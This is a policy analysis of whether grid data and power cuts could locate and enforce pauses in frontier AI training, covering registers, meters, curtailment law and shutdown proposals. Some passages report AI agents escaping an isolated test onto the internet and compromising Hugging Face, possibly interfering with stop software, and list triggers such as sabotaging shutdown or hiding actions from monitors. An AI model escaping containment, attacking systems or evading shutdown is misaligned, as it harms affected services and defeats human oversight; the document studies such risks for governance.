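A developer may have slowed or paused training during a shortage without anyone outside the company knowing. It could lower its chips' power caps for two hours on a hot afternoon and have no reason to announce it. Some developers may have done so in Texas in January, when high prices gave them a reason to use less power. The federal orders would not reveal such a case, because they require PJM to list the generators it directs to run, not the computing that stops. But the orders cannot have forced a training run to stop in PJM's region in the first seven months of 2026,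 since PJM never used its authority over data centres in that time.

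## What grid connections reveal about AI training

To pause a training run, a government would first have to know where it was. Grid authorities can find most of the largest data centres, because anyone who wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to request them. Their records also show roughly how much computing a site could support, but not whether it trains models, which models it trains, or for whom.

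### What grid authorities collect

PJM's register of large loads, which FERC approved in October 2026, is the most detailed of the new records. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), the July proposal for the register, called for each site's location by utility area, its connection points, its load in megawatts, the start date for each increment of load, any new power supply the customer was bringing, and the size and fuel of its backup generators. T&D World reports that the approved register covers location, capacity supply and ramp schedule. Some of the other fields may have changed.

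A site's grid connection capacity limits how many chips it can run. The London trial's 96 GPUs drew about 130 kW, or 1.35 kW each. At that rate, a 500 MW site could run at most about 370,000 of them, and fewer after allowing for cooling. Epoch AI already makes estimates of this kind, but a ramp schedule would also show, before the building is finished, how much power a site expects to use.

Information on backup generators may be just as useful for oversight, because it shows which sites could keep computing after the utility disconnected them.

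| Record | Sites covered | Main contents | What it shows about the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's register | 50 MW or more | Location, load, ramp schedule, power supply | At most a general description of the load |
| Texas disclosures under SB 6 | New or expanded connections above 75 MW | Backup generators | Nothing |
| European Union reporting | Data centres with more than 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly energy and water use, waste heat, services to the grid | Nothing about the type of work |
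| Hydro-Québec's blockchain tariff | 50 kW or more of blockchain computing | Declared use and capacity | Whether the computing is for blockchains |

The US Energy Department wants closer tracking of projects for financial reasons. It told FERC that continuously tracking whether a project starts, shrinks, is late or never opens could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The same tracking would also show an AI regulator which large sites were close to opening.

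### What the records leave out

PJM designed the register to help decide which sites would lose power first, so its fields describe electricity. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, describes it as the foundation of the curtailment scheme that FERC later rejected. The customer named in an entry is typically the utility or power supplier, and the July list has no field for the company that owns the chips or the one that decides what they run. The chip owner and the company that decides what runs are different at many sites, including the Oracle and OpenAI project in Saline Township.

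The list does include a "description of Large Load" and an open-ended item for additional details. PJM could presumably use either to ask about AI training, but it has given no sign that it intends to.

Some training sites could also stay off the register. PJM's proposal adds up all the load at a site within a one-mile radius, so a company could not avoid the 50 MW threshold by giving each building its own connection, but it could do so by building four 45 MW sites several miles apart. Together they might hold more than 100,000 GPUs, though the company would need very good links between them to train one model. A site with no grid connection would not appear on the register.

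### Québec's tariff for blockchain computing

Hydro-Québec, the utility owned by the province of Québec, already classifies some customers by what their computers do. Its Rate CB applies to electricity for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", mainly cryptocurrency mining, when at least 50 kW of equipment is dedicated to that use. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out the current terms alongside changes the utility proposed in June.

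All service at this rate is curtailable. With two hours' notice, Hydro-Québec may limit a customer to 5% of its highest demand in the past 12 months, for up to 300 hours a year. A miner with a recent peak of 100 MW would have to cut its demand to 5 MW. If the utility cannot reach the customer's representative, it treats the customer as having refused.

Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry*, a web page for applicants, gives the same limits. Another Hydro-Québec page says customers must keep within their "authorized demand" during curtailment, which would be a much weaker requirement. The tariff sets the actual terms, so the 5% limit is the one to rely on.

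These terms would be strict for an AI developer. Idle H100 chips still draw about a fifth of their full power, so a training site could not get down to 5% by pausing its chips. It would have to switch most of them off and restart the run from a checkpoint. If Hydro-Québec used all 300 hours in four-hour blocks and each restart took 20 minutes, the run would lose about 325 hours, or 3.7% of the year.

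The penalty might not be enough to make an AI company comply. Electricity above the 5% limit costs C$1,000 per MWh, which is probably far more than a miner can earn from it. But the PJM planning study assumed that an AI data centre earns about US$900 per MWh, so an AI company might prefer to pay.

Hydro-Québec finds out about blockchain use mainly by requiring customers to declare it. Applicants must accept the blockchain terms by email before they request a connection, and projects of 50 kW or more need the provincial government's authorisation. The utility charges a higher price for unauthorised blockchain use, and in June it proposed raising that price from about 19 to 50 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. A draft regulation described in RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* would add up a customer's requests over four years for the same site and use, so the customer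 could not stay below the threshold by splitting a large request into smaller ones.

The blockchain tariff is a good precedent for asking customers what they use their computers for, but a weaker one for checking their answers. It defines blockchain use by equipment "dedicated to cryptographic calculations". Most Bitcoin mining uses machines built only for that purpose, so an inspector can recognise them by sight. GPUs, by contrast, can switch between training a model and running one for users. A tariff for AI training would therefore have to depend on what the chips were doing at a given time, which an inspector could not tell by looking at them.

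In February 2026, Hydro-Québec proposed a separate rate for large data centres (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). A rate for data centres as a group would not by itself distinguish AI training from web hosting.

### Declaring which work can be interrupted

In 2026, some advocates of AI oversight proposed that large AI sites declare their workloads as part of their grid connection terms. An operator would say which work it could delay or interrupt, and which work supported services such as hospitals or payments. Sites that gave more useful information might get a faster connection or a better price. Broader versions would also cover a site's main customers and whether it trained frontier models. Some advocates also want emergency shutdown powers.

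A separate authority would check the declarations, so grid operators would not have to judge the risks of AI. Similarly, an electrical inspector approves a building before the utility connects it.

Part of this would take companies little extra work, because software that manages power already needs similar information. In the Phoenix trial, each job was labelled with how much it could slow down. A grid operator also has its own reason to ask, because it needs to know how much load a site can drop and what that would affect.

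A list of interruptible work is a poor guide to where training happens. Suppose a 500 MW site declares 150 MW of small experiments as interruptible and 350 MW of other work as protected. The protected part could include both a frontier training run, which the company would not want to interrupt, and a service that a hospital relies on. The declaration would help a grid operator, but a government looking for the training run would learn almost nothing from it. The government would need to ask about the type of work separately from its priority. Even then, reinforcement learning would be hard to classify, because some of its servers do inference as part of training.

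The declared megawatts are fairly easy to check. If a site claims it can interrupt 150 MW, the grid operator can ask it to do so and watch the meter. A company that exaggerated to get a faster connection would risk failing the test, unless it made up the difference with batteries. The test would not catch a company that described a training run as inference.

### Can a power meter distinguish training from inference?

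No published study appears to have measured how accurately a utility could tell training from inference using only a site's total power data. It may sometimes be possible, because the two use power differently. A synchronous training run makes the site's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Inference requests arrive separately, so their effects partly cancel out, and total power use tends to vary with the time of day.

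Checkpoints can also be visible in a data centre's power use, which drops abruptly when a training run pauses to save and rebounds when it resumes. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a grid operator could detect training from these drops, but a company that used their scheme to warn the operator about checkpoints would reveal that it was training a model, even if it kept the details private.

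Ordinary meter readings would miss most of this. Suppose a 500 MW site falls to 100 MW for 30 seconds while it saves a checkpoint. A 15-minute average would show a drop of only 13 MW, or 2.7%, which a change in cooling could equally cause. Over longer periods, data centres in general look much alike. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) describes their consumption as nearly constant.

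A meter would need to take more than six readings a second to follow swings of up to three cycles per second. Instruments this fast are already used on parts of the transmission network, so a government could require them at large sites. But the meter would record the whole site's power use, and a training run might share the connection with inference, batch jobs and cooling.

Companies may also use batteries or filler calculations to smooth out the pattern and stay within limits on power swings. These limits protect the grid, but they could make training runs harder to detect. A strong, regular rhythm in a site's power use would be fairly good evidence that it was training a model, but steady power use would be little evidence either way.

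Even an accurate test could produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 of a region's 100 large data centres are training frontier models, and a test classifies each site correctly 95% of the time. The test would flag about five real training sites and about five others. A government could use such a result to decide where to send inspectors, but cutting a site's power on that basis alone would be risky.

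The company's own records would be much more informative. An inspector with job logs like those Li studied at Alibaba could estimate how much power the listed jobs should use and compare the total with the meter. If the logs accounted for 200 MW and the chips were using 400 MW, something would be missing from the logs. The inspector would also need readings from the site's own generators and batteries, since the utility's meter does not count the power they supply to the chips. This comparison could reveal missing jobs, but detecting a false label on a listed job would require a closer inspection of the software.

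### Who would hold the information

PJM's plans for its own register became less open within a month. Its June draft, *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026), described an "informational public dataset". By July, PJM proposed to share site data only with states, utilities, power suppliers, its market monitor and federal regulators, and to publish totals where confidentiality rules allowed. The American Public Power Association describes similar restrictions in the plan PJM sent to FERC.

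An AI regulator would not automatically have access unless it was one of those state or federal bodies. Even with access, it would find nothing about a particular model in the listed fields.

Companies would object more strongly to sharing workload data than power data. A competitor could use the start date and size of a training run to predict when the next model will arrive. Georgia Power has already treated its whole contract with OpenAI as a trade secret. A list of the buildings that hold the most capable models would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and sending it to every utility in a region would give them many places to steal it from.

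Québec's tariff requires a more limited form of information sharing. Municipal utilities must send Hydro-Québec copies of certain agreements with blockchain customers, and Hydro-Québec must keep them confidential. An AI authority could similarly keep the details of large training runs confidential and tell the grid operator only how many megawatts a site could drop, how quickly and for how long.

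A government could misuse a cloud company's customer list to watch journalists or political opponents, since the list would include many people and organisations with no connection to frontier AI. Limiting a reporting duty to the largest training runs would avoid most of this risk, because few customers can pay for runs that large. Extending the duty to everyone who uses a finished model would give the government far more personal information but little more information about training.

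## Whether power cuts could enforce a pause in training

A government that knew where a training run was would still need a way to stop it. Some advocates of AI oversight propose that governments be able to cut power to particular frontier AI sites in a declared emergency, under agreements negotiated in advance and a fixed procedure for regulators, grid operators and security agencies. They see this as a crude backup for controls on chips and software, which might fail for different reasons than a power cut would.

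### The argument from curtailment

Large training runs already stop and resume, losing little more than the time the chips are off. Utilities in Texas and transmission operators in SPP's region must be able to disconnect large new sites, and the software in the London trial cut a cluster's power within about a minute. A company could therefore hardly claim that a pause was technically impossible or would ruin its model, and it should lose less from a pause than people often suppose.

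A breaker might also work when software fails. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out of a test onto the internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that can do this might also interfere with the software meant to stop them, but a switch that a person operates by hand would be harder for them to interfere with.

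However, Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Until then, a government with the power to disconnect data centres would not have known which one to disconnect.

There is good evidence that training can stop for a few hours and then resume. It could probably resume after longer stops too, because a stored checkpoint should still be usable after six weeks. The evidence that sites are ready for a pause is weaker, because their generators and control software help a company keep its largest training run going through a shortage.

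### Curtailment and an oversight pause compared

The table compares a typical curtailment agreement with an order to pause training.

| | Curtailment agreement | Oversight pause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | Keep the grid reliable | Reduce a danger from AI |
| Trigger | A shortage or an overloaded line, which the grid operator can measure | Evidence about a model or a company, which experts may dispute |
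| Depth | Often part of a site's power, such as 1,000 of 3,200 MW in Georgia | All of a training run, even if the site stays on |
| Duration | Hours at a time, up to a few hundred hours a year | Weeks, months or longer |
| Target | One site's grid draw | A training run or a type of research, at every site where it takes place |
| On-site power | Usually an acceptable replacement | Would defeat the pause |
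| Moving work elsewhere | Acceptable, and helpful to the local grid | Would defeat the pause |
| Restart | When supply recovers | When someone judges that the danger is low enough |

A developer could keep training through a power cut by using on-site power or moving the job to another site. An oversight order to pause training would therefore have to cover the computing itself, wherever it runs and whatever powers it.

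A power shortage is also an easier trigger for an outsider to check than the danger of a half-trained model. PJM can show that its reserves have fallen below a required number of megawatts, but no comparable measure exists for a model's danger, and the model's abilities may not be clear until the company tests it.

### How much computing each would remove

Suppose a utility cuts a third of a site's power for 100 hours in a year, and the site's computing also falls by a third during those hours. Suppose also that a government stops a similar site completely for six weeks.

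- Curtailment: 1/3 × 100 hours ÷ 8,760 hours = about 0.4% of the year's computing
- Six-week stop: 42 days ÷ 365 days = about 11.5%

At the revenue assumed in the PJM planning study, a 500 MW site would lose about $15 million from the curtailment and about $460 million, roughly 30 times as much, from the full six-week stop. If a company agrees to the curtailment, that is therefore only weak evidence that it could tolerate the full stop.

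Restarting hardly affects the comparison, since a 20-minute restart would add only 0.03% to a stop of 1,008 hours. Most of the cost of a long pause comes from the chips being off, so the reassuring evidence about restart costs covers only a tiny part of the total.

A government could lower that cost by stopping only the training run and letting the company use the chips for its customers, but this would be harder to check. Readings from a site's grid connection and generators can show that the whole site has shut down, but not that its chips have switched from training to other work.

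A company that pauses alone for six weeks also falls six weeks behind its rivals, whereas an order that applied to all of them would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. In a July 2026 open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not name any particular tool.

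### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons in 2026, and neither needed to cut power to do it.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company trained and tested at smaller scale. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

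OpenAI's pause was much more selective than a power cut could be. In its research clusters, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed each job before letting it resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more secure systems. Disconnecting the building would have stopped that work along with everything else.

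The closest real case to a six-week pause is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety or security incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

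Anthropic delayed the start of a training run, which is easier than stopping one in progress. It also continued its other research, and this greatly reduces the delay's effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

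Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of both waiting periods, so its results are not independent of Lifland's. "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) means AI far more capable than people.

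| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
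| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

All these numbers depend on a very uncertain forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The large gap between six weeks and three days is easier to believe, because final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at the companies Epoch AI studied. If every company switched off all its research computing for six weeks, the delay would probably be much closer to six weeks.

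A government that cut power to stop one famous training run might therefore gain very little time. To gain more, it would have to limit research computing as a whole, and limiting a site's power supply is a poor way to do that. Suppose a 500 MW site uses 200 MW for research and 300 MW to serve customers. If the government limits the site to 350 MW, the company can reduce the power it uses for customers to 150 MW and leave its research untouched.

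A waiting period would be even harder to enforce through power cuts, because it restricts what a company does with a finished model. The same chips could run that model for a paying customer or for the company's own researchers, and an electricity meter would not show the difference.

Outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the dates come only from Anthropic.

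### Could a government use its grid powers against AI risk?

The US Energy Secretary probably could not use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the basis of the 2026 backup-power orders, to stop a dangerous training run. The section mentions emergencies from "other causes" as well as shortages, which would give a government lawyer an argument. But it authorises orders about generating and delivering electricity, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court read it as a narrow last resort. A judge would probably be sceptical of an order that withheld power from a customer when the grid had enough electricity.

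The government would have a better case if an AI system were attacking the grid itself, because the emergency would then concern the electricity supply, and disconnecting the site running the system might help end it. Attacks on the grid are only a small share of the dangers people have in mind when they propose an oversight pause.

Curtailment contracts and tariffs provide little basis for cutting power to enforce a pause in training. The conditions for curtailment in the public ones concern the grid, so a utility that cut power for another reason could breach its own terms. FERC could not easily add such a reason because it has limited authority over retail customers.

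Using curtailment powers to enforce a pause in training could also make the grid less reliable. Companies accept curtailment because they can estimate how often shortages will occur. If an AI regulator could use the curtailment clause to shut a site for months, some developers might refuse to sign or build their own power plants instead. The grid operator would then have fewer customers whose power it could cut in a shortage, and the regulator could shut down fewer sites.

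Utilities and officials can already cut power for reasons other than a shortage. California utilities switch off lines in some areas to reduce the risk of wildfires, and some building codes let officials disconnect a building that is an immediate hazard to life or property. These are useful precedents for a new law, but in both cases the danger comes from the wires or the building, whereas an AI model may cause harm elsewhere while the data centre itself is safe.

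In June 2026 the US government used an existing legal power to stop two AI models. Perez recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the directive is unpublished. Anthropic restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

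The directive worked quickly, but it affected far more people than it named. It also applied to finished models, so it is weak evidence of whether the government could stop a model's training. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

### Pause buttons and off switches

Most detailed proposals for halting AI development rely on controlling chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing. They combine three kinds of control:

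- limits built into the chips, such as a cap on the total calculations they may do or a licence they need to keep working
- tracking of chips and their buyers
- export controls and limits on chip production

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not include electricity in their list of mechanisms. A power cut only postpones a training run, whereas a cap on computing can stop it permanently. As examples of thresholds, they mention 10^25 calculations for a training run and 10^20 calculations per second for a cluster. A cluster working at that rate would reach the training-run limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a utility cut its power for 100 hours, it would reach the limit 100 hours later.

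A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as companies find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise it regularly. They also acknowledge that some of the mechanisms in their proposal are not ready, especially those that require changes to chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a broader "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Under their proposal, governments could build the Off Switch now and decide later whether to use it to impose a "Halt". The Halt would last until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue safely, which might take decades.

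Barnett and Scher concentrate on specialised chips and model security, and ask, as an open research question, what other levers exist. Electricity is a plausible lever for the largest sites, but a minor one. A curtailment agreement provides for interruptions of hours, and a country that wanted to halt frontier training for ten years would do better to control the chips than to keep data centres disconnected.

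Perez surveyed 40 instruments on AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. None fully sets out who coordinates a stop, what the company must preserve, or when the system may run again. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop the system, and for most other harms it was mostly the legal authority to do so.

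He proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency authority over the "infrastructure layer". His summary does not specifically mention electricity, though that authority could cover power supply.

Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, usually safely, but a process plant must be shut down in the right sequence. A gigawatt AI data centre is closer to the process plant, because abruptly losing its load can disturb the grid. AI agents add a further difficulty, since stopping them in one place may leave them running in another.

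### What a new law would need

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is the closest proposal in the US Congress to a general power to stop AI systems. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no means of shutting the system down directly, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November.

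As introduced, the bill would probably not cover a model in training. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A model still in training has no customers, so a law on pausing training would have to apply before a model is offered to others. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

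The bill's triggers include an AI system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Most of these are signs that something has already gone wrong. Amodei suggests blocking the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This could prevent harm, but it requires tests that can find a dangerous capability before training is complete. The amount of computing used in training is much easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

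A government sometimes needs to act before its evidence is complete. OpenAI's monitoring rules offer a possible model. When an alert suggests that an AI system has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would suit a short pause of one job. Shutting a large site for six weeks should require much stronger evidence, which officials could collect during the short pause. Perez proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the companies' evidence.

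A pause order could expire after a few days unless the government renewed it with new evidence, much as the 2026 backup-power orders expired unless PJM obtained an extension. A court or an independent panel could review each renewal. Short orders would suit AI emergencies less well than heat waves, which end on their own, but they would make it harder for a government to leave an order in place out of habit.

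Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) refers to the risk that a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it requires emergency orders to be proportionate. The Energy Department's backup orders exempt hospitals, but a hospital may depend on software running in a data centre elsewhere. A law would therefore need to protect the services a data centre supports. Officials could do this only if the company had told them in advance what those services were.

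Perez finds that existing rules almost entirely neglect how to restart after a pause. In Anthropic's staged return in June and July, for example, the company first trained a filter that blocked the known way around its safeguards. A law could similarly let small tests resume first and large runs later. A company would also have to agree a ramp rate with the grid operator, since restarting a gigawatt of chips at once could cause as much trouble as stopping them.

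Cutting the power could then serve as a last resort against a company that defied an order. The Kill Switch Act would fine such a company up to $20 million a day. A 500 MW site earns about $11 million a day on the PJM study's revenue figures, so the fine would be a strong deterrent. OpenAI's planned 3,200 MW campus in Georgia would earn about $70 million a day, so its owner might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. Losing power would be a much stronger threat, if the order also covered on-site generators.

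### Objections and replies

Officials could abuse the power to shut down data centres, for example to punish a company that had displeased them or favour its rival. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. He also thinks companies might do only what the law required and stop competing on safety.

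Supporters reply that governments will intervene in an emergency whether or not a good law exists. The June directive is evidence for this, since it came without a published legal basis or a specific finding. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training, but only through a well-defined administrative process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects any such process to involve disputed judgments and sees "many huge problems" with giving governments this authority. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

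This answer is reasonable for orders addressed to a company, which can contest them while keeping its records and its other services running. It is less convincing for power cuts, which take effect before anyone can object and leave everyone at the site without service.

The harm to other users could be large. Frontier training used only half of the computing power at the site Lu and Xu simulated, so disconnecting that site to stop the training would halt an equal amount of other work. Officials could use advance declarations of critical work to decide what to spare, but a utility's breaker usually cannot cut power to one job without cutting it to others in the same building, so the company would have to stop the chosen jobs itself. A government could rely on this only if the company cooperated, in which case cutting the power would be unnecessary.

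Foreign training is probably the hardest objection to answer. A US power cut would have no effect on a data centre in China, and a long American pause might let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei gives this as a reason for calling a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal for one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

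How much a pause would reduce the American lead over China depends on how long it lasts. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a complete six-week stop would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills Amodei recommends for this purpose.

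A pause of several years would need an agreement between governments. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside their own interests. If governments did agree, each could enforce the pause at home through whatever powers its law provided, including control of the grid.

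Any long pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing down could postpone cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They still recommend that the United States prepare now for a possible slowdown, by taking steps that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated. By that standard, planning a safe shutdown procedure for the largest AI sites is easy to justify, because the grid needs one anyway. A legal power to cut a site's electricity because of AI risk would be much harder to justify.
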